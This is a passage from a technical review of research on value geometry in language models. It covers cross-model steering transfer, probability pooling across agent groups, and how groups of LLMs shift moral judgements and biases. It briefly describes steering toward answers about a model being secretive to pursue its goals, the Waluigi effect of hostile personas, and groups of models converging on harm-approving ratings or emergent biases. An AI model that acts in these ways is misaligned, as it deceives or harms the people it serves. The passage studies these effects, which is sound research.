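More capable language models still shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the trend in global similarity mostly disappeared. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the whole geometry. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are too large to count as no trend, though unbiased CKA, which removes the inflated diagonal by formula, shows no trend. All 204 pairs of models agreed better than chance on both local and global measures, so the dispute is over whether global agreement grows with capability.

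Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction at a given layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word, there or later in the text. They compared the angles between these directions using a form of CKA that corrects for width. Models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling. Within families, the score rose with size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off. Global agreement between language models can therefore be high without increasing over the range of sizes that most value studies cover. However, these directions were for single words, and the angle between the directions for the words "justice" and "loyalty" may differ from the angle between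 the directions for those values.

### Shared relations and shared distances

The measures that lost their trend differ from the one that kept it in two respects. CKA covers all the items while the neighbour score covers only close ones, but CKA also depends on how far apart items are, whereas the neighbour score depends only on which items are close. In September 2026, You and colleagues separated these two differences. They needed a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. Their score is the share of links that two models have in common:

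S = (links in both trees) / (n − 1)

If universalism, benevolence, achievement and power lie in that order along a line in one model, its tree links each value to the next. A second model with the same order but different gaps between values has the same tree, so the pair scores 1. Two unrelated trees of 20 values would share about a tenth of their links.

On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also rose with capability after calibration, and it had a correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score. The researchers then applied their distance weighting. When a 10 per cent difference in length cut a link's weight to about 0.39, agreement fell to 39 per cent of its original level for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. Stricter settings also flattened the rise with capability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations at both scales.

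The tree partly reflects local structure, though, because it always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links therefore join nearest neighbours, so the two scores were bound to be similar. There is strong evidence that models share relations more than exact distances, but weaker evidence that they share relations between distant items.

Wu and Khosla reported in October 2026 that models agree more on global geometry than on local geometry, which appears to be the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found. Wu and Khosla point out that the two studies addressed different questions. Wu and Khosla compared global and local agreement within the same pairs of models, while Gröger and colleagues examined how agreement changes as models become more capable. Global agreement can be higher than local agreement even if only local agreement increases with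 capability. The studies also used different local measures. Two models that share the same ten neighbours can still get a low score on neighbourhood-weighted RSA if they rank those neighbours differently.

If the same holds for values, a small model's value geometry should be more reliable about which values are related than about the exact angles between them. An engineer could use it to guess that steering towards achievement will affect power, but not to predict the size of the effect.

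### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee that a finding about one model applies to another. A more direct test is to map a direction from the small model into the large model's activation space and see whether it has the same effect there.

To build the translation, researchers run the same texts through both models and fit a map:

h_large ≈ A h_small + b

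A steering direction v is a difference between two activations, so the constant b cancels and the translated direction is Av. A probe w is translated differently because it turns activations into a score, and that score has to stay the same in the new model. If M maps the large model's activations back to the small model's, the translated probe is Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped.

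Suppose the large model doubles the small model's first activation, so that (3, 1) becomes (6, 1). The steering direction (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1). The probe (1, 1), which adds the two activations, becomes (0.5, 1), because the first activation must count half as much to give the same sum. Converting a probe as if it were a steering direction, or the reverse, would give the wrong direction even if the map between the models were perfect.

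The map should be fitted on different texts from the ones that define the values, because some linear map will carry almost any 20 directions onto any other 20.

Within a model family, steering directions often carry over:

- *Llama 3:* In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors from models with one and three billion parameters mostly had similar effects on the eight-billion-parameter model. The map came only from the vectors that the models use to score output words.
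- *Gemma 2:* *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a vector from the 2B model that changes the language in which the 9B model responds.
- *Qwen3:* In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a 1.7B model shortened the reasoning of models with up to 235 billion parameters and reduced how often they expressed doubt. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each model.

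Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, came closer to studying values. They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by being secretive. They steered Gemma 2 9B with its own vectors and with vectors translated from the 2B model, and the two sets of answers correlated highly on most tasks. But they calculated these correlations across questions at a fixed steering strength. A model that favours "yes" on one question and "no" on another will tend to do so under either vector, so the correlation can be high even if the vectors have different effects. With no steering, it would be exactly 1. It would be better to compare the changes that each vector causes. They also added the constant b to the translated vectors, which adds the same extra steering to every vector.

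A direction translated from one model to another can work less well for steering than for probing. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The translated probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the receiving model's above-chance performance, while the translated steering directions had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the model's own. Steering did worse than probing in 11 of 12 cases, although nine cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance. The map between models fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss.

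In *VERS*, by contrast, steering transferred well but reading did not. The reading tool turns a model's activations into a written explanation and then rebuilds the activations from the text. The rebuilt activations captured 63 per cent of the original variation on the tool's own 1.7B model, but only 33 to 39 per cent on two larger models. Rebuilding a whole set of activations is much harder than reading off one property, so this drop doesn't conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's results.

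A successful transfer doesn't show that two geometries match, because under a general linear map, 20 value directions could all keep their effects while the angles between them changed. A rotation is a stricter test because it preserves those angles. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words and used them to transfer the directions for 300 other words between language models from different families. They then checked side effects, such as whether steering towards "dog" raised "puppy" more than "carburetor". In late layers, the side effects of a rotated direction correlated at 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own direction, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map. A rotation therefore preserved most of what a linear map could transfer. But they matched the models by size, so the result shows agreement between families, not between small and large models.

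### Predicting the side effects of value training

Value directions would be more useful if the angles between them predicted what happens when developers train a model on one value. A blog post from May 2026, *may research note*, tests this with nine constraints taken from published rules for AI models, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. The researchers trained OLMo-2 7B on each constraint separately and measured how the training affected its adherence to all nine. The effect of training on constraint i on adherence to constraint j is

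M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(j)) / (1 − a(j))

where a(j) is how often the model follows constraint j before training and a(i, j) is how often it does so afterwards. If adherence rises from 40 to 70 per cent, M is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, which means that training closed half of the gap.

The researchers also computed a vector for each constraint by taking the difference of means between answers that respected it and answers that violated it. The cosines between these vectors had a rank correlation of about 0.32 with the 72 effects of training on one constraint and testing on another. Training a second model on the same constraints predicted these effects with a correlation of about 0.63, which the researchers treat as a realistic ceiling. The vectors reached about half that correlation, and they predicted the effects better than comparisons of written descriptions of the values did.

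Cosines could not have predicted the effects perfectly. The cosine between two constraints is the same in both directions, but training against white lies may reduce stereotyping more than training against stereotypes reduces white lies. The nine constraints give only 36 distinct cosines. They also come from only three topics, so some of the correlation could arise merely because constraints on the same topic have similar vectors and affect one another.

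The side effects of training also correlated significantly between OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 32B. This result compares only the models' behaviour, and the researchers did not report value vectors for the larger model.

### Comparing two models directly

Most studies of value geometry compare each model with a human template, which says surprisingly little about how similar the models are to each other. If two tables of angles have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same template, the correlation between them can lie anywhere in the range

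r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If a small and a large model's value geometries each correlate 0.4 with the Schwartz circle, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.68 to 1. The two models may therefore resemble the circle in quite different ways.

The *may research note* compares two models directly, OLMo-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, the researchers computed vectors for 20 statements about how an AI should behave, taken from a public exercise in writing rules for AI, and made a table of the cosines between them. They describe the two tables as highly similar but don't quantify the similarity. On a two-dimensional map of the OLMo vectors, duties to do good formed one cluster and duties to avoid harm formed another. A second dimension appeared to separate values about individual conversations from values about society. The two models are almost the same size, so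 this comparison doesn't show whether value geometry is stable as models grow.

To test that, researchers could extract the same 20 directions from several sizes of one family and calculate RSA between the tables, with shuffled value names as the baseline. They would also need to correct for noise, since a small model's table may be less reliable. Extracting each model's table twice, from different texts, gives its correlation with itself. Psychologists have long used such figures to estimate what the correlation between two measurements would be without noise:

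corrected r = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

Suppose a small model's two tables correlate at 0.5, a large model's at 0.9, and the two models' tables with each other at 0.54. Dividing 0.54 by √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.8, so most of the apparent difference between the models would be measurement noise. If much more reliable tables gave a corrected correlation near 0.54, the models would really arrange the values differently.

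## How combining agents changes the values of the whole

A group's values depend on both its members' preferences and how the group combines them. Two teams with the same members can rank options differently if one averages its members' probabilities and the other multiplies them. The group's value geometry may therefore differ from its members' because of how it combines their preferences, even if no member has changed.

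### Two ways to pool the same members

Suppose two AI agents advise a town on how to spend a grant. The town can spend it all on a library, spend it all on a sports hall, or split it between the two. Each agent gives each option a probability, which for now stands for how strongly the agent favours it.

| | Library | Split | Sports hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
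| Group, by averaging | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Group, by logarithmic pooling | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Averaging is also called linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to 1:

linear: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o)

logarithmic: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z

Here o is an outcome, the weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and Z is the rescaling factor. With equal weights, the library and the sports hall each get √(0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.245, and the split gets √(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.3. The three values add up to about 0.79, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. The split comes last under averaging but first under logarithmic pooling.

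Changing the weights doesn't remove the difference between averaging and logarithmic pooling. Logarithmic pooling can never rank the split last, whereas averaging can never rank it first, because either the library or the sports hall always gets at least 0.35.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive both rules from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

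KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) log(P(o)/Q(o))

Linear pooling minimises the weighted sum of KL(member‖group), which is large when the group gives little probability to something a member considers likely. Logarithmic pooling minimises the weighted sum of KL(group‖member), which is large when the group gives a lot of probability to something a member considers unlikely. Linear pooling therefore keeps some probability on every member's favourites, while logarithmic pooling favours options that no member strongly opposes.

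Under logarithmic pooling, a member that gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero vetoes it, however small the member's weight. A very low probability is much weaker than a veto if the weight is also low. With a weight of 0.01, a probability of one in a million reduces the outcome's score by only about 13%. Linear pooling allows no vetoes. It is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which the group picks one member with probability equal to its weight and lets that member decide.

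Both rules are used in real systems. Engineers use logarithmic pooling when they average several language models' scores for the next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Picking one of the models at random to answer each request is linear pooling.

### What happens to utilities and distances

Lee and colleagues treat the logarithm of a probability as a utility. Taking logarithms of the pooling formula gives

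log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + β₂ log P₂(o) − log Z

Since log Z is the same for every outcome, it doesn't affect any preference. The group's utility is therefore a weighted average of its members' utilities, so it stays within their span, the set of all their weighted sums. If every member's utility is a weighted sum of a fairness score and a security score, the group's is too, and its weight on each score lies between the members' lowest and highest weights for that score.

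Averaging probabilities offers no such guarantee and can reverse a preference that all the members share. In the grant example, each member's utility is −0.51 for its favorite option, −1.20 for the split and −2.30 for its least favorite. A coin flip between the library and the sports hall is worth an average of −1.41 to each member, so both prefer the split. For the group formed by averaging, the split is still worth −1.20, but the library and the sports hall are each worth −1.05, so the group prefers the coin flip.

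Even under logarithmic pooling, the group's geometry can look like neither member's. The table shows the differences in utility between the options.

| | Library and split | Split and sports hall | Library and sports hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| Member 2 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| Group, by logarithmic pooling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The library and the sports hall are the furthest apart for both members, but they coincide for the group because the members' opposed preferences cancel out. A researcher who compared the tables might mistakenly conclude that working together had transformed the agents' values. The group's utility is easier to recognise on a map whose axes are the two members' utilities, where it is the position along a diagonal.

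### Majority votes that go in circles

Majority voting can give a group preferences that no utility function can represent. If three members rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. A utility function would have to assign A a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A, which is impossible. A single model that switches between these rankings produces the same cycle, but in the group each member's own preferences are consistent.

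Without a utility function, the group has no utility differences to compare with its members'. A researcher could still fit one to the votes, but the result would be misleading. Each option wins one contest and loses one, so a Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score. The resulting map would place them at a single point, as if the group were indifferent, although it clearly prefers one option in every pair.

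The group's final choice would also depend on the order of the votes, so an observer who saw only the final choices would be learning about that order. The group chooses C if it first compares A with B and then the winner with C, but it chooses A if it first compares B with C and then the winner with A.

A reward model gives each response a single score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, such a model can represent a majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If three voters rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6 per cent. But with at least three voters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options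 grows.

A cycle among options that nobody would choose does little harm, so it also matters whether some option beats all the others. Liu and colleagues show that such an option also becomes unlikely as the number of options grows. With three voters, the probability that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of options, so quadrupling the options about halves it. The result holds even if some options are more popular than others, as long as the differences stay within fixed limits.

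These proofs assume that voters draw their rankings independently. Agents built on the same model probably agree much more often than independent voters would, and Mazeika and colleagues found that even models from different developers have similar utilities if they are capable enough. Cycles may therefore be rarer in teams of language models than the theorems suggest.

### When every member gains

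A group may hold together better if all its members do well out of it. Lee and colleagues investigate when this is possible. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and its welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because developers train language models to give high log-probability to the text they see. An agent gains by joining a group if its expected welfare is higher under the group's distribution P than under its own distribution Pᵢ:

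Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

Neither adviser in the grant example gains from being combined with the other. Each has an expected welfare of −0.90 alone, −1.33 under logarithmic pooling and −1.35 under averaging. No other rule could help them both, because their welfares total −1.80 when they act alone and no single outcome gives them a total above −2.41. Lee and colleagues prove that incompatible groups like this exist at any size.

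With only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can never both benefit from logarithmic pooling. If agent i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the group gives it x, the formula becomes

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

An agent therefore gains only if the group assigns a higher probability than the agent does to the outcome the agent favours. But the group's probability always lies between those of its members. If two agents give a plan probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the group gives it 0.79, so the first agent gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

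With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain. The proof uses agents that agree on a favourite outcome but differ on the alternatives, as in this example about a product launch.

| | Launch as planned | Add a feature | Cut the price | Each member's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.33 |
| Member 2 alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.33 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.20 |
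| Averaging | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.56 |

Logarithmic pooling suppresses an alternative that either member considers very unlikely, which leaves more probability for the launch they both favour. Averaging keeps both alternatives and makes both members worse off.

Averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. The weighted total of the members' gains is

Σ βᵢΔᵢ = [Σ βᵢH(Pᵢ) − H(P)] − Σ βᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ)

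where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An average of different distributions is more spread out than its members are on average, so the part in brackets is negative. The KL terms can only lower the total further, so at least one member must lose.

### Agents inside agents

A member of a group may itself be made up of subagents. Under logarithmic pooling, replacing the member with its subagents leaves the group's distribution unchanged, provided that the subagents' distributions pool to the member's and their weights add up to its weight. But Lee and colleagues prove that a subagent can lose even if the member it belongs to gains.

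In the launch example, member 1 could consist of two equally weighted subagents. The first assigns the three outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so it favors adding a feature. The second assigns 0.996 to the planned launch and nearly all the rest to adding a feature. Pooling them gives member 1's distribution. Member 1 gains 0.13 by joining the group, but the first subagent loses 0.80 because the group almost never adds a feature. The second loses 0.18 because it assigns the launch an even higher probability than the group does. Similarly, a company can benefit from a merger that all its departments would have opposed.

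Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution without zeros can be split into any number of distinct subagents, from two upward, so finding such a split is no evidence that a model contains subagents. An observer also can't work out the subagents from the combined distribution. The two opposed advisers pool to (0.31, 0.38, 0.31), but two moderate advisers who both started with that distribution would pool to the same result.

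The paper also uses pooling to model the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Some users have found that training a chatbot to be helpful makes it easier to draw out the opposite behaviour. In the model, training gives more weight to a benevolent persona but must keep the overall distribution close to the original. If the added weight alone would change the distribution too much, training must offset it, for example by giving more weight to a hostile persona or less to other benevolent ones. Lee and colleagues describe this as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified such personas in any trained model.

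### Whether a distribution is a set of values

All these welfare results assume that an agent's probabilities reflect what it wants. The assumption comes partly from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it prefers and acts to make those predictions come true. A hungry agent, for example, assigns a high probability to finding food.

But many predictions don't reflect what the predictor wants. A doctor may expect a patient to die and still do everything to prevent it. A language model completing a crime novel gives high probability to a murder because the story so far makes one likely.

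The two-outcome impossibility theorem no longer holds when an agent's welfare is separate from its beliefs. Suppose two agents want opposite outcomes, and each is nearly certain that the outcome it doesn't want will happen. Pooling their distributions makes both outcomes equally likely, which gives each agent a better chance of what it wants. Lee and colleagues use a construction of this kind, which needs only two outcomes, to prove that everyone can gain.

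Even if a distribution expresses a goal, the goal could be to match the distribution or to bring about its most likely outcome. The log score implies the second. In the grant example, member 1 has a welfare of −0.90 under its own distribution, but −0.51 if the town always builds the library, its most likely outcome. If the goal were to match the distribution, a natural measure of welfare would be −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is zero when the group's distribution equals the agent's own and negative otherwise. No agent could then gain by joining a group, so the theorem for three or more outcomes would also fail.

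The results also depend on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. Both grant advisers give the split a probability of 0.3 and spending everything in one place a probability of 0.7. If these were the only two outcomes, the advisers would agree completely and either pooling rule would keep the 0.3. With three outcomes, logarithmic pooling raises it to 0.38. This is a practical problem for language models, because they can phrase the same decision in many ways. Dividing one decision among ten phrasings lowers the probability of each phrasing, and so its apparent utility, even though the model's preferences haven't changed.

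A distribution over outcomes also describes one situation, whereas a value is a priority that holds across many. Lee and colleagues analyse one step at a time and leave the preceding text out of their notation. A researcher trying to infer a value like fairness would have to see how the distribution changes between situations. The mathematics of pooling applies to any distributions, but researchers need this additional evidence to call the pooled distributions "values".

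### Groups with goals of their own

Pooling assumes that the group's preferences are some blend of its members'. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes a system whose goal belongs to none of its parts. The paper analyses actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic tries to predict rewards accurately, and the actor tries to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither has the actual reward as its goal, but together they behave like a single agent that maximises it. The goal comes from how the parts respond to each other, so no weighted average of their utilities would reveal it.

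Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as one agent if that description correctly predicts what the group will do, including after someone changes its members. Any system can be described as maximising a utility that is the same for every outcome, so they exclude such trivial descriptions and require the group to respond to changes in its circumstances.

They tested the idea in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The utility of each citizen was

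U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers lowered a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new outcome. They then tried to predict it by treating each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form. The baseline predictions simply assumed that nothing had changed.

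| Voting rule | Prediction error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The VCG rule chooses the level with the highest total utility and charges voters for the losses they cause others, which removes the incentive to lie. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the same form as each citizen's utility, so it is unsurprising that treating the country as one agent fits well. This reasoning doesn't apply to the median rule, but treating the country as one agent still removed 89 per cent of the error under that rule.

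Under the random dictator rule, the description did worse than the baseline. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict which citizen will be drawn. A country run this way has no stable utility, but it has a distribution over pollution levels, which is the linear pool of its citizens' choices. It could therefore count as an agent by Lee and colleagues' criteria but not by Jørgensen and colleagues'.

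Other writers disagree about how readily to treat a group as an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose motivations differ from those of their members. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns against assuming that a collective is an agent merely because its members interact, and asks for evidence that it maintains its own organisation and has its own standard of what counts as surviving. A company might pass this test, but a few chatbots that vote on an answer and then shut down probably would not.

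### One kind of object at every level

If a team's values and its members' values are different kinds of thing, there is no direct way to compare them. Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that AI safety lacks a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, and lists three requirements for one:

- It should use the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails, because a contract is not an agent.
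- It should be expressive enough for real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a group that gains agency at its members' expense.
- Its objects should represent intentions in some way, for example as goals or beliefs.

Majority voting fails the first requirement because it can turn three consistent rankings into a cycle. Logarithmic pooling meets it because it combines distributions into another distribution, but it meets the third requirement only if distributions represent goals.

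Pooling does less well on the second requirement because it only describes how members influence the group, and groups also change their members. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit helped found, gives the example of a group that turns its followers into cultists. In their 2022 announcement, the researchers call for a "vertical game theory" covering influence in both directions. They note that social choice theory, the study of voting and similar rules, usually treats individuals as fixed and only deals with how to combine their preferences.

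A reviewer of Kulveit's post proposed a small model of when a set of agents has a shared intention. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip coins, each could be acting sensibly toward its own goal, for example because it expects the other to exploit any predictable choice, but the pair has no joint intention. A single agent with a utility for each of the four possible results could do at least as well by picking the best result directly, so flipping both coins could never be its uniquely best choice.

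Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on pooling, is looking for a "scale-free" theory, which would apply equally to a person's inner drives, a person, a company and a country. In a comment on Kulveit's post, Ngo distinguishes this from a hierarchical theory, which could have three layers that each work differently. Ngo hopes eventually to search the weights and activations of neural networks for the patterns of interaction such a theory predicts, and so to map the motivations of advanced models.

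Ngo doubts that a weighted average of utilities is the right way to combine agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. An agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities will give all the cake to whoever has more weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care who gets the cake. Either way, it can't value fairness between them. The problem is less severe if each extra slice matters less than the last, because equal weights then favour an equal split.

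Ngo proposes instead that agents agree on procedures that each has reason to follow, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. But such a procedure need not have any goals, so, like a contract, it risks failing Kulveit's first requirement. Ngo hopes that bargaining would lead to procedures that do have something like beliefs and goals, such as the prices in an internal prediction market and the results of internal votes, but nobody has proved that it would.

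The more basic objection is that the parts of an AI system may not be agents in any useful sense. Kulveit suggests thinking of a trained model as containing smaller AIs, one of which cares about being helpful and another about being harmless. One commenter replied that a group of agents is a poor description even of the human mind, and expected the same to be true of advanced AI systems. Their components would have different abilities and tendencies, but having different tendencies would not make them agents. Another commenter warned that the rules can change between levels, as they do in physics, so a theory that works for companies may not work for circuits.

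The objection is strongest inside a single network, where the analyst decides how to divide it into parts. A commenter on the research group's announcement pointed out that a three-layer network could count as one agent or as three that pass messages, and that this would make no difference to how it learns. If several divisions fit equally well, researchers have to choose between them by how well they predict behavior. A researcher who claims that a model contains a "helpfulness agent" should be able to predict the model's behavior in a new situation better than someone who describes the same activations as a direction or a feature.

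The objection is weaker for a team of separate language models, because researchers can question each member alone and then question the team. They also often know the pooling rule, because it is written in the code that counts the votes or passes the messages.

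## Measuring the values of groups of language models against those of their members

Researchers have begun to question language models alone and then in groups, and the answers often differ. Most of these experiments measure a shift on one scale, such as how acceptable the models rate a harmful act. A group's answers can shift on such a scale without any change in which values are close and which conflict. The results therefore show that groups can differ from their members, but they provide little evidence about the geometry of the groups' values.

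### Moral judgements alone and in company

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. A model working alone wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, aiming for consensus. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

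Groups were more willing than single models to approve of direct, personal harm. Discussion raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.59, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Discussion had no significant effect when the harm was caused indirectly, such as by flipping a switch. The table shows the overall effect for each model.

| Model | Increase in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
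| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

One published discussion concerns a parent who must hand over one child for a lethal experiment or lose both. Two copies of a model took turns rating the parent's choice, and their scores were, in order, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. One of them gave it a 7 in private afterwards. The early replies all opened by praising the previous message.

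The simplest kind of conformity can't explain this result on its own. If each copy only moved towards the other's rating, scores of 2 and 4 would both become 3 and the average would stay the same. Something else must also raise the ratings, perhaps the reasons for leniency that accumulate with each reply.

Differences between the prompts could contribute too. The solo prompt asks for a private opinion, while the group prompt sets consensus as the goal and invites the models to adjust their views. Group members also read and write far more text before their final rating. A useful control would have a single model revise its own argument six times, with no mention of other participants. Keshmirian and colleagues leave the roles of conformity and group make-up to future work.

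The study used more than one scale. One questionnaire separates impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone) from instrumental harm (willingness to hurt someone for a greater good). Scores on several such scales make up a profile of shifts, which is closer to a geometry than a single rating is, though it contains no distances between values. The direction of the shifts is uncertain because the text reports that groups scored higher on impartial beneficence overall, but the figures for individual models show no significant rise in any of the six and a significant fall in three. If the signs of those figures are reversed, the rise they show in instrumental harm for five models would actually be a fall.

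### How turn order changes a verdict

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) directly measured conformity and the effect of turn order. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was at fault in 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum. The models either answered simultaneously and then read one another's answers, or took turns, so that later speakers saw the earlier verdicts before answering. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

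When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of debates, while the other two changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. GPT-4.1 was far more likely to agree with the other model when they took turns. Nearly 90 per cent of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did.

To separate these tendencies, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the verdicts. In simplified form, the log-odds that a model gives a particular verdict are

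baseline + α × (1 if it gave this verdict last round) + γ × (number of earlier speakers this round who gave it)

The baseline depends on the model and the dispute. A further term, omitted here, covers other verdicts from previous rounds. The table gives α and γ as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Each matching verdict earlier in the round |
|---|---|---|
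| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

The same group of models can seem to hold different moral views depending on the order in which they speak. In three-way debates that GPT-4.1 opened and Claude closed, more than 70 per cent of disputes ended with the person who posted the story cleared of blame. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

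Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had a language model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. They measured overlap as the number of values two explanations shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. In simultaneous debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, overlap rose by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent in those that stayed deadlocked. Shared values may have produced the agreement, or models that adopted an opponent's verdict may have adopted the opponent's reasons too. In rounds where the models agreed, overlap averaged about 0.4 to 0.5, not far below the 0.53 between the labelling model and a human judge. The labels may therefore be too noisy for this measure to detect much closer agreement.

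Overlap shows whether two models both appeal to honesty but not whether they treat honesty as close to autonomy, so it doesn't compare the geometries of their values either.

### Biases that appear only in a population

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler task. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "her" or "his", and then exchange their choices. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues with new pairs until nearly all agents use the same word. All the agents in a population run on the same model.

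The researchers compared an agent's bias before it had met anyone with the share of 1,000 runs in which the population settled on each word. They tested four models on 11 pairs of words and found three kinds of departure:

- Amplified bias: Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that started with a mild preference settled on the preferred word almost every time.
- New bias: GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African". The share of runs that ended this way rose with population size from 63 to 100 per cent.
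- Reversed bias: Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

A group of agents can develop a bias that none of them shows at first if they are more likely to repeat some words than others after a successful match. Suppose each agent initially picks "African" and "White" equally often, but after a successful match repeats "African" 95 per cent of the time and "White" only 80 per cent. Early matches are equally common for both words, but those on "African" last longer and spread.

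A test of a new agent covers only one of the 1,365 memories that five encounters with two words can produce. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory, and used these probabilities to simulate whole populations. The simulations closely matched runs with the actual models. So the members' behaviour predicted the group's, but only once the researchers had measured it in every situation the group could put them in.

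Larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, those that reached agreement always settled on the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The game rewards matching, so conformity is the mechanism here rather than a rival explanation. The researchers also randomised the order in which the prompt listed the words. But the prompt asks the model to predict what "Player 1" will do, so the results may partly reflect how the model expects a player to behave. The measure is again a single scale, the probability of choosing one word over another, and a preference for a word in a game is at most loosely related to a value.

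### Communities with more or less of a value

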